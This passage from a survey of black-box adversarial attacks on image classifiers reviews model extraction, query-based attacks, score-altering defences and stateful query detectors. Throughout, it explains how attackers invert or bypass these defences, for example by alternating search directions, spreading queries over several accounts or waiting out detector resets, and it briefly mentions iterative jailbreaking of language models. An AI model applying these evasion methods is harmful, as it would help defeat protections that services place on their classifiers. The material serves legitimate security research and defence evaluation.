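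In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) prove that an attacker can also learn a ReLU network with one hidden layer from on the order of h log h gradient queries, where h is the number of hidden neurons, regardless of how many features the input has. According to *SoK*, a 2026 survey of attacks that use explanations, learning the same network from labels takes at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of features. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, a copy of a convolutional digit classifier needed 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries to reach 95% accuracy. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

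An attacker who only wants adversarial examples can use the explanations as the gradients for PGD, at one query per step, without copying the model. This works only if the explanation shows whether increasing each pixel's value raises or lowers the score. A heat map that shows only how strongly each pixel matters omits these signs, so the attacker would have to find them another way.

### When a copy is worth the queries

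If copying a classifier takes E queries and a query attack takes q queries per image, copying uses fewer queries in total once the attacker has more than E/q images. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per image against ResNet-50. At that rate, the threshold is about 90 images for one of Papernot and colleagues' surrogates, which took 6,400 queries, and about 16,000 images for Jagielski and colleagues' network with 100,000 weights, which took 1.2 million queries to copy. For Ito and colleagues' smallest networks, compared with DPAttack's average of 180 label queries, the threshold is about 30 million images. The comparison is rough because the query attacks were on photographs and the copies were mostly of digit classifiers, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

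The extra queries make the attack more reliable. Examples from the recovered networks always fooled the target, while those from Papernot and colleagues' better surrogate worked 84% of the time, even with a budget three times as large. The extra queries might be worthwhile for an attacker who can query the target now but will get only one attempt later. They might also be worthwhile for an evaluator who wants to measure distances to the decision boundary, since a rough surrogate is useless for that.

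Solving for the weights of a linear model that returns probabilities takes fewer queries than most attacks on a single image, so whether the attacker needs a copy hardly matters. To attack a deep network, the attacker usually needs much less than a copy. Tramèr and colleagues suspected in 2016 that extracting a model is harder than evading it. The proofs for convex classes also suggest this, and the later experiments support it.

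## Experiments in altering the outputs

A defender who answers queries can control what each answer reveals by returning only the label, shortening the scores, adding noise to them, or reshaping them to mislead an attacker. These changes are easy to make because the classifier stays the same. But they don't remove its adversarial examples, so an attacker who gets around the altered outputs can still find them.

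### Returning only the label

An attacker who gets no scores cannot tell whether a small change has lowered the margin. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this weakens an attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. They allowed 2,500 queries per image for both Square Attack, which keeps random changes that lower the margin, and RamBo, which uses only labels. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

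| L2 budget | Square Attack (scores) | RamBo (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 94.78% |
| 1.5 | 0.31% | 94.10% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 10.38% |

With a perturbation budget of 1.5, which allows a typical change of about 7/255 per pixel value, the label-only attack fooled the network on almost no images. With a budget of 2.5, or about 11/255 per value, it succeeded on most images. These figures overstate how well releasing only labels protects a classifier, because they come from one attack, RamBo, and later attacks such as DPAttack are much faster.

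Honest users lose any indication of how sure the classifier is. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) give the examples of doctors who act only on confident predictions and engineers who use a small gap between the top two scores as a sign that an input is unlike the training data.

### Fewer classes or fewer digits

As a compromise, a service can return scores for only the few most likely classes. This hardly affects an untargeted attack, because until the label changes, the margin depends on only the top two scores, and both are listed. A targeted attack is harder, since the target class may not be listed. But the attacker can start from a picture of that class, as label-only attackers do, and gradually change it towards the original picture while keeping the target class on the list.

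Rounding the reported probability hides small changes. In the two-feature classifier, the score at (3, 1) is 3, which gives a probability of 0.953. If the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker sees 0.95. Lowering x1 by 0.05 still gives 0.95, but lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.94, so the attacker only has to take larger steps. Rounding hinders the attacker more when the classifier is very confident. Every score from about 5.3 to 10 gives a reported probability of 1.00, so within that range the attacker learns no more than they would from the label alone.

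Attackers can get around rounding to two decimals by starting near the decision boundary, where probabilities change fastest and even the rounded values reveal a great deal. Users lose at most half a percentage point of precision. These conclusions come from arithmetic, not an experiment. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding as a defence against copying a model, and it was weak there too.

### Adding noise

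Adding noise to a classifier's outputs makes it harder for an attacker to compare two answers. Suppose the two-feature classifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. Lowering x1 by 0.1 reduces the true score from 3 to 2.8, but an attacker who queries each point once will see a decrease only 61% of the time. If the attacker queries each point 25 times and averages the scores, the noise in each average shrinks by a factor of √25, to 0.1, and the attacker sees a decrease 92% of the time. Noise therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't rule it out, and each halving of the remaining noise takes four times as many queries.

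Defenders have added noise to a classifier's inputs or to its outputs. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add it to every input before classification. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) does the same with one extra line of code and reports that this worked against eight attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) adds noise to the outputs and rightly limits its claim of protection to cases where queries have a realistic cost.

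According to Qin and colleagues' analysis, the effect of input noise depends on its size relative to the attacker's test steps. If the two are equal, their limit on the number of queries is about six times what it would be without noise, and if the noise is twice as large, about fifteen times. But Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this limit shows only that the attack needs at most that many queries, while a defender wants to know that it needs at least that many. Qin and colleagues' experiments support this objection for small noise. When noise and steps were both 0.01, a standard gradient-estimating attack almost never failed.

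The attacker can respond to the noise by taking larger steps, but these make the gradient estimate cruder. Raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender can respond by adding more noise, but this lowers the classifier's accuracy. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, input noise of 0.02 lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by 3.4 points and that of an ImageNet network by 2.1 points.

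Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, random logit scaling, multiplies all the logits by one random positive number, drawn anew for each query. This changes the gaps between the logits but not their order, so the predicted label stays the same. With a score of 3, a factor of 0.5 changes the reported probability from 0.95 to 0.82, and a factor of 2 changes it to 0.998.

The attacker used Square Attack against a CIFAR-10 network, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, including repetitions. The attacker either queried each candidate once or repeated the query and averaged the answers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

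| Defence | Once | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 79.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 66.2% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Without any defence, the attack succeeded on every image. Averaging ten answers per candidate barely helped the attacker, because it could then try only a tenth as many candidates. Averaging 25 helped it against every defence. When it averaged 100, input noise became a more effective defence again, probably because the attacker ran out of queries.

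Random scaling does best in the table, but averaging is an inefficient way to attack it. One random number multiplies all the logits, so their ratios don't change. If the true logits are 6, 3 and 1 and the factor is 2, the service returns 12, 6 and 2. The gap between the first two classes grows from 3 to 6 and the gap between the next two from 2 to 4, but the first gap is still 1.5 times the second. An attacker who tracks that ratio doesn't need to repeat queries, and the label changes when the ratio reaches zero. *Random Logit Scaling* tests an adaptive attack that only averages, so the table probably overstates the protection the narrow range provides.

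The wide range is harder to undo because about 99% of the factors between 0.5 and 1,000 are above 10, and multiplying a score of 3 by 10 already gives a probability that any service would print as 1. Most answers then contain little more than the label. The method also worsens calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The average gap between the two rose from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 with the narrow range and 4.5 with the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues recommend the method for services whose users care mostly about the label.

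### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues proposed misleading the attacker systematically. Their defence, AAA (for "adversarial attack on attackers"), changes the logits after the classifier has finished. The simpler version, AAA-linear, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and turns each interval upside down:

reported margin = 2τ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m

Here m is the true margin in logits, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who finds a change that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the altered margin rise from 1 to 2, and discards the change.

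The defence also moves the scores towards calibrated values, which can benefit honest users. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5% and accuracy stayed at about 94.8%. Under Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a budget of 8/255, the defended network kept 80.6% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for an undefended network and 67.4% for an adversarially trained one. Against QueryNet, an attack that also trains surrogates on the target's outputs, AAA-linear kept only 49.6%.

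If the slope always points the wrong way, the attacker can follow it in reverse by keeping the changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues tried this, and with only 100 queries it reduced AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. They argued that a real attacker would not know about the defence and would need many queries to work it out, but that argument relies on the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs advised against. An attacker who knows the formula can also undo it by applying it a second time. A reported margin of 2, for example, becomes the true 4, apart from the small adjustment for calibration.

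Chen and colleagues' other version, AAA-sine, replaces the upside-down intervals with a wave, so the reported margin sometimes falls and sometimes rises as the true margin falls. An attacker who only minimises the reported margin gets stuck in a trough, and one who only maximises it gets stuck on a crest. In the researchers' tests with 100 queries, the defended classifier kept at least 76% accuracy whichever way the attacker searched.

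An attacker can get past the wave by alternating between minimising and maximising its objective. Fu and colleagues switch from minimising to maximising after 23 steps in a row without improvement, then switch back when they get stuck again. Dashtbani and colleagues call the same tactic the Pendulum attack. Against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946. The wave still slows attackers down, but one with a few thousand queries usually succeeds.

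### A broken line

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth curve will give the attacker stretches to follow, so their Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into pieces. It too divides the margin into intervals of length τ. If t is the height of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the reported height is one of two values:

- upper branch: hτ + (1 − h)t
- lower branch: hτ − ht

With the tested settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the upper branch is 1.8 + 0.7t and the lower branch is 1.8 − 0.3t. A better adversarial candidate gets a lower reported value on the upper branch, as it should, but a higher one on the lower branch. The defence switches branches every 0.12 units of true margin, so neighbouring inputs often land on different branches.

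| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | upper | 3.90 |
| 2.82 | lower | 0.954 |
| 2.70 | upper | 3.69 |
| 2.58 | lower | 1.026 |

An attacker at a true margin of 3.00 who tries a candidate at 2.82 accepts it because the reported value drops sharply. Every better candidate that doesn't change the label then has a reported value above 0.954, so an attacker who minimises gets stuck. Switching to maximising helps briefly, since 1.026 is higher than 0.954. But about half the candidates land on the upper branch, where a higher reported value means a larger true margin, so the attacker starts moving away from a label change.

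Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended networks classified correctly, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. They tried the standard and reversing versions of the attack, one that accepts a worse candidate half the time, and one based on simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates often at first and less often later. The table shows WideResNet-50's accuracy in percent.

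| Attack | Undefended | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 53.3 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Random acceptance | 36.4 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Annealing | 58.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Reversing | 5.9 | 55.7 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |

The reversing attack cuts AAA-linear's accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2% but barely affects the Dashed Line Defense, which has the highest worst-case accuracy in the table, 60.9% under annealing. But annealing is a poor attack. It leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%, while the standard attack reduces it to 1.6%. The 60.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a good adaptive attack.

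The supporting theorem has a similar problem, because it covers only a version of the defence that picks the branch at random and an attacker who only minimises. If the true margin starts at 6 or above and each step changes it by less than 0.5, the attack's chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries. In the experiment, the standard attack fooled the network on almost 30% of the photographs, so many real attacks must fall outside those conditions.

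An attacker could also take a more direct approach and compute the true margin from the reported one. With fixed settings, the two branches never overlap, so the attacker can tell which one produced a report, contrary to what Fu and colleagues' case requires. Within each interval, lower-branch reports lie below 1.8 and upper-branch reports above it, so an attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true margin from a single answer. A report of 0.954, for example, must come from the lower branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.954)/0.3 = 2.82. An attacker who does not know the settings can still learn the product hτ by reaching the decision boundary, where the reported margin approaches 1.8 on both branches. The defence would offer no protection against this inversion, which none of the four attacks in the table attempts.

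Fu and colleagues discuss an attack on the randomised version, which can give two different answers to the same query. The attacker repeats the query until both values have appeared and keeps the larger, which always comes from the upper branch. Fu and colleagues say this takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both heads and tails. Because of this attack, they recommend the fixed version.

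### Bending the implied direction

The Gradient Confusion Defense is meant to control the direction an attacker moves through the input space. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), the defender computes how each logit changes with each pixel for every query. The defender has the weights, so this adds only about 15% to the running time. An optimiser then searches for probabilities that keep the same top class, stay close to the true ones, and imply a gradient as close to opposite the real one as possible.

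The optimiser approximates the slopes an attacker would measure. It calculates the slope of each probability with respect to the logits from the probabilities themselves, using a fixed formula that holds for an ordinary classifier. An attacker measures slopes by comparing answers at neighbouring inputs, which may give a different result.

Against Square Attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, the defence did better on CIFAR-10 than the others that Javeri and colleagues tested. The last column of the table shows how much each defence changed the probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the changes added up over all classes.

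| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Average distortion, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0 |
| Input noise | 80.5% | 0.11 |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 0.26 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 0.33 |
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 0.28 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 30.7% | 0.58 |

The protection distorts the probabilities that honest users receive. A distortion of 0.58 means that 0.29 of the total probability has moved from some classes to others, enough to turn a reported 95% into 66%. It also exceeds the optimiser's limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities afterwards.

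I would not put much weight on Javeri and colleagues' explanation for why the defence works. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the implied direction averaged 25 to 28 degrees from the true one, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. But an attacker who is 27 degrees off still makes 89% of the progress per step that the true direction would give. By Javeri and colleagues' own theorem, a random search misjudges only about 15% of its steps at that angle. Something else must be stopping most of the attacks, possibly irregular jumps in the scores that the optimiser returns.

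On ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, the defence did less well. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of the images, compared with 26.7% for AAA-sine. The table gives the success rates of two adaptive attacks that Javeri and colleagues tried next.

| Defence | Averaging ten answers | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.0% | 30.1% |

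The comparison uses the better of the two adaptive attacks on each defence, which gives 30.1% for the Gradient Confusion Defense and 40.5% for AAA-sine. However, both adaptive attacks did worse against the Gradient Confusion Defense than the plain attack had, so its worst result on this network is 33.8%. Neither adaptive attack was designed for this defence. One uses averaging to remove randomness, but the defence has none, so nine of every ten queries gave the attacker no new information. The other, Pendulum, exploits the regular wave in AAA-sine. Nobody has yet reported an attack built around the Gradient Confusion Defense's actual weaknesses.

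Javeri and colleagues did not test the Dashed Line Defense, so the two newest methods have not been compared directly. Their published figures come from different networks and query budgets, and each method's inventors chose the adaptive attacks used to test it. AAA-sine also looked safe against the attacks its inventors chose, but other researchers then found that alternating directions works against it.

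### Attackers who ignore the scores

An attacker facing any of these score-shaping defences can ignore the scores. AAA, random logit scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and the Gradient Confusion Defense all leave the labels unchanged, and the labels determine the boundary. A label-only attack therefore works exactly as well as it does on the undefended classifier, and none of the four can protect a classifier better than returning only labels would. At best, they let users keep some of the information in the scores while limiting attackers to what they could do with labels alone. Fu and colleagues, Dashtbani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues all acknowledge that their methods do not stop label-only attacks. The defences also do not stop attacks that transfer from a surrogate.

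An attacker who kept trusting the scores would be making a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' own figures, AAA-linear kept 63.5% accuracy under Square Attack with an L2 budget of 2.5. The label-only attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 10.4%, and AAA would have made no real difference to that. On ImageNet, when random scaling with the wide range was used as the defence, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 48.5% of photographs, even with 10,000 queries. DPAttack, with the same L-infinity budget of 0.05, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of photographs using at most 1,000 labels.

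A defence can hinder a label-only attack only by changing some labels. Input noise does this near the boundary, where a slightly different picture may fall on the other side. But Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that disrupting these attacks takes heavy noise, which reduces accuracy too much if applied to every query. They add noise only when the highest probability is below a threshold, assuming that ordinary images usually get confident answers while attackers mostly send queries near the boundary.

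The ImageNet experiments used a threshold of 0.3 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all the probabilities. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 1.5 on Inception-v3. Targeted label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, were then run on 100 ImageNet photographs. These attacks always end with an image that an undefended classifier gives the chosen label, but their success rate against the defence was 0%. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.7 reduced the success rate to nearly 0.

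Aithal and Li got these results using the attacks' original code with default settings, but an attacker who knew about the noise could adapt. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.28 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 999 classes. The largest of 999 noise values is typically about 0.32, so some unrelated class will usually rank first. The true top class still ranks first about a third of the time, while each of the others does so less than 0.1% of the time. An attacker who repeats the query ten or twenty times and takes the most common label will almost always get the right one. Telling apart two classes with nearly equal probabilities would take more repetitions.

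The 0.3 threshold used on ImageNet also leaves parts of the decision boundary unprotected. Where two classes share almost all the probability, each has about 0.5 at the boundary between them, so the defence adds no noise there and an attacker who finds such a stretch can follow it. The higher threshold on CIFAR-10 prevents this, but a service with a thousand classes that raised its threshold above 0.6 would lose close to 5 percentage points of accuracy.

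## Experiments in watching the sequence of queries

Altering a classifier's outputs changes what each answer reveals but doesn't stop the attacker from sending more queries. A defender can also examine the queries themselves. Most query attacks repeatedly send the same picture with slightly different changes. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that HopSkipJump, for example, uses about 96% of its queries to test small random changes around one point. People who use an image classifier for its intended purpose rarely do this, so stateful detection judges each query in light of earlier ones. It doesn't change the scores or labels, so a service could combine it with a defence that does.

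### Fingerprint, compare, act

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps these detectors share. The service reduces each input to a fingerprint, a short summary that is similar for similar inputs. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries and stores it. If the match is too close, the service refuses to answer or bans the account.

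*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind for images. A neural network computes a fingerprint of each query, and the service stores each account's fingerprints separately. When a new query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in that store, the service bans the account. An attacker with several accounts therefore gets about 50 queries from each. This limit was a serious obstacle when attacks took tens of thousands of queries, but it no longer is. In Feng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed two accounts on average, and SurFree, a label-only random search, needed three. Four other attacks needed 14 to 21. All six succeeded on at least 98% of images.

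Blacklight, from 2020, keeps one store of past queries for all users, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into short segments and computes a hash of each segment, a code that changes completely if anything in the segment changes. With a rounding step of 50, brightness values of 110 and 120 both round down to 100, so light noise leaves many segments unchanged. Blacklight keeps 50 hashes per picture and refuses a query if about half of its hashes match those of an earlier query. Looking up a hash is fast, which matters with a store this large. Even so, the service has to empty the store about once a day.

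### Attacks adapted to the detector

When the detector refuses a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. The detector therefore acts as a second classifier with its own boundary, which the attacker can learn about by querying. Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks to use this information. Their attacker did not need to know which detector was running, or whether there was one at all. The table gives results on ImageNet with the Blacklight detector running. NES estimates a gradient from scores, and QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions.

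| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average queries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES (scores, targeted) | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack (scores) | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump (labels, targeted) | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA (labels, targeted) | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree (labels) | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack (labels) | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

The zeros somewhat understate the older attacks, because the test stopped them at the first refusal. SurFree reached 71% just by trying something else after each refusal. The three targeted attacks stayed at 0% that way, so their success came entirely from the adaptation. At the prices that commercial services charged in 2023, the adaptation's extra queries cost between less than $1 and about $18 per adversarial example.

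Blacklight's default settings have also failed against newer attacks. Liu and colleagues found that Blacklight detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time but missed a randomised version of DPAttack.

### Honest users who send similar pictures

A defender can make the detector stricter, so that it also matches queries that are further apart. When Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the share of honest queries refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of fingerprints can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

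Some honest users send near-identical pictures all day, for example from a security camera whose background never changes. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera stills. They compared their detector with Blacklight at its default settings and with a version they had tuned for accuracy.

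| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight could avoid the false alarms only by missing a third to a half of the attack queries. (The false-alarm figures are best compared only with each other. Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as the share of honest queries that set off an alarm, and in another as the share of alarms that honest queries set off.)

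Their detector first groups similar queries, using a fingerprint with a random element that the attacker cannot see. It then checks how the classifier's scores change within each group. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores drift as the attack proceeds, whereas the scores of camera stills should fluctuate without a trend. The idea is sensible, but the main experiment made it look better than it is, because the researchers shuffled the camera stills and kept the attack queries in order. Shuffling would have removed any natural drift, such as that caused by a person slowly walking into view. In a smaller test on 100 sequences of successive stills, the detector raised no false alarms, which partly answers this objection.

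Lee and colleagues also report that the detector withstands Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks, because changes large enough to escape the first stage spoil the attack. On ImageNet, though, the detector took about 45 queries to identify an attack, more than the median of 11 queries that Square Attack needed against an undefended ResNet-50.

For language models, similarity between queries is an even weaker sign of an attack. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that honest users often send similar requests. The defender therefore also has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

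### Looking at the shape of an attack

An attacker can keep every pair of queries far enough apart to avoid a match and still leave a recognisable pattern. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, building a graph. Legitimate queries form small, scattered groups, while an attack forms a large tree because the attacker tries many changes around one point, moves to a better point and starts again. The detector scores each group of more than 15 queries for overall similarity, and a neural network then examines the shape of the suspicious ones.

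Li and colleagues tested this on four collections of images. PIHA, in the table, is a detector like Blacklight with a different fingerprint.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries caught | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| False alarms | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Average queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Success of adapted attacks | 77.6% | 87.7% | 4.1% |

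The last row is for the adapted attacks from 2023. Their best result against the new detector was 20%, for Square Attack on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues explain that this attack sometimes succeeds within ten queries, before the detector has a graph to analyse.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.04% is low enough depends on how rare attacks are. In these tests, one query in a hundred came from an attack, and 98% of the alarms were correct. If the proportion were one in 10,000, a million queries would include about 100 from attacks and set off about 400 false alarms. Four out of five alarms would then concern honest users. That is tolerable if the service only refuses a query, but much less so if it closes the account.

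Park and colleagues look at the changes between successive pictures, not at the pictures themselves. Suppose an attacker adds three random noise patterns, u₁, u₂ and u₃, to the same picture and sends the results one after another. The changes between queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random patterns with many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is always close to −0.5. When the queries are unrelated photographs, the cosine varies widely. The detector collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram, which a small neural network classifies as an attack or normal use.

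The detector caught between 99.4% and 100% of the queries from six attacks, on networks it had not been trained with. Park and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks and found their detector much more robust to them than earlier designs. But the method relies on the order of the queries, so traffic from other users, or an attacker who alternates between accounts, would presumably break up the pattern. A fast attack such as Square Attack also usually finishes long before the detector has accumulated 256 cosines.

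### The 2026 retests

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested both detectors and *AdvQDet* (2024), which compares pictures using an image encoder trained to recognise altered copies. All three had reportedly reduced the success of the 2023 attacks to about zero. Ali and colleagues used Square Attack and a new attack, DazzlePatch, which makes successive queries look like unrelated pictures. The number of runs matters because a service has to clear its store from time to time, and an attacker who is caught can wait until then and start again. Success is cumulative over the runs, and in the longer series the budget grew to the value shown.

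| Detector | Attack | L-infinity budget | Runs | Success | Queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind the Gap | Square Attack | 0.05 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | Square Attack | 0.05 | 1 | 32.5% | 98.1% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 5 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 15 | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
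| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 53.0% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The first row is the most damaging because Square Attack dates from 2019 and was not adapted to the detector, which even had a full history before the attack began. But Park and colleagues did not include Square Attack among the six attacks they tested, and it doesn't add the kind of noise that produces their pattern. Their classifier had learned to recognise only particular attacks.

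In the second row, the detector caught nearly every query, but the attack still succeeded on a third of the images. It probably succeeded within the first few queries, before detection. Li and colleagues had tested Square Attack only under L2, where Ali and colleagues also found a success rate of 1%.

AdvQDet did best, usually detecting an attack within three queries, but this sensitivity also causes false alarms. In a test on German traffic signs, at the looser of two settings, 91% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 matched a sign of a different class, as did 99.5% of those for 80. At the stricter setting, the rates were 32% and 73%. AdvQDet answers a matched query with the stored label of the earlier picture, so an honest user who sends a picture of one speed limit sign could receive the label for a different one.

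The higher success rates required many runs and visible changes of up to 9% of the brightness range. With one reset a day, 22 runs would take three weeks. Li and colleagues had estimated that waiting out the resets would take an attacker 333 days on average, but that average includes very slow attacks. By their figures, Square Attack needs 346 queries on ImageNet and can make about 17 before being detected, so it would take about 20 days.

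### What a flagged query costs

None of these detectors asks whether the content of a query is objectionable. On a social network that filters nudity or violence, that is usually the first thing to get an attacker into trouble. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier gives it the label that the attacker wants to avoid. An accepted query costs next to nothing, but a flagged one can lead to throttling or suspension. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

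(total queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty).

They counted both kinds for existing attacks on a ResNet-50, treating each photograph's original class as the forbidden one. At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. They then redesigned several attacks to learn as much as possible from accepted queries. The totals below for the redesigned attacks are calculated from their ratios. The L2 attacks ran until the median change was 10, and RayS ran until it was 8/255 in L-infinity.

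| Attack | Total queries | Flagged | Total, redesigned | Flagged, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (L2) | 9,731 | 4,975 | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | 2,873 | 1,528 | about 520,000 | about 840 |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 1,752 | 953 | about 1.1 million | about 610 |
| RayS (L-infinity) | 328 | 244 | about 390 | about 103 |

OPT needs the most total queries of these attacks, but its redesigned version makes fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump. An attacker can make OPT's distance measurements almost entirely with queries that the classifier accepts, whereas about half of the single-query checks in Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are bound to be flagged. The redesigns cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

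The penalty determines whether that is worth a million extra queries. On these figures, redesigned OPT has a lower total cost than the original HopSkipJump only if the penalty is more than about 6,300 times the basic cost. For redesigned HopSkipJump, the threshold is about 3,300 times. RayS is worth redesigning at almost any penalty.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio from Meta's and X's published rules. In 2023, Meta blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one, which leaves the L2 attacks close to break-even. Against a commercial nudity detector, the redesigned RayS attack made 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. At seven violations per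 account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The estimate assumes that new accounts are the attacker's main expense and that nobody links the accounts to each other.

### Attacks that leave no trail

An attacker who builds the adversarial example on a surrogate sends the target only one query, the finished example. A stateful detector has no similar earlier query to match it with, and if the example works, the classifier doesn't flag it either. The detector can help only if the example fails and the attacker tries again with the same picture. Feng and colleagues treated such attacks as a separate problem and left them out of their tests, and according to Ali and colleagues, nobody has systematically tested stateful detectors against them.

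Training the surrogate on the target's answers does require queries that the defender can see. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that, for a content filter, the attacker would need labels for forbidden pictures as well as harmless ones, and would incur penalties for the forbidden ones. But the attacker has to collect these labels only once, and an attacker who finds a public model for the same task doesn't need them at all.

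## Deployed systems: tests, incidents and surveys

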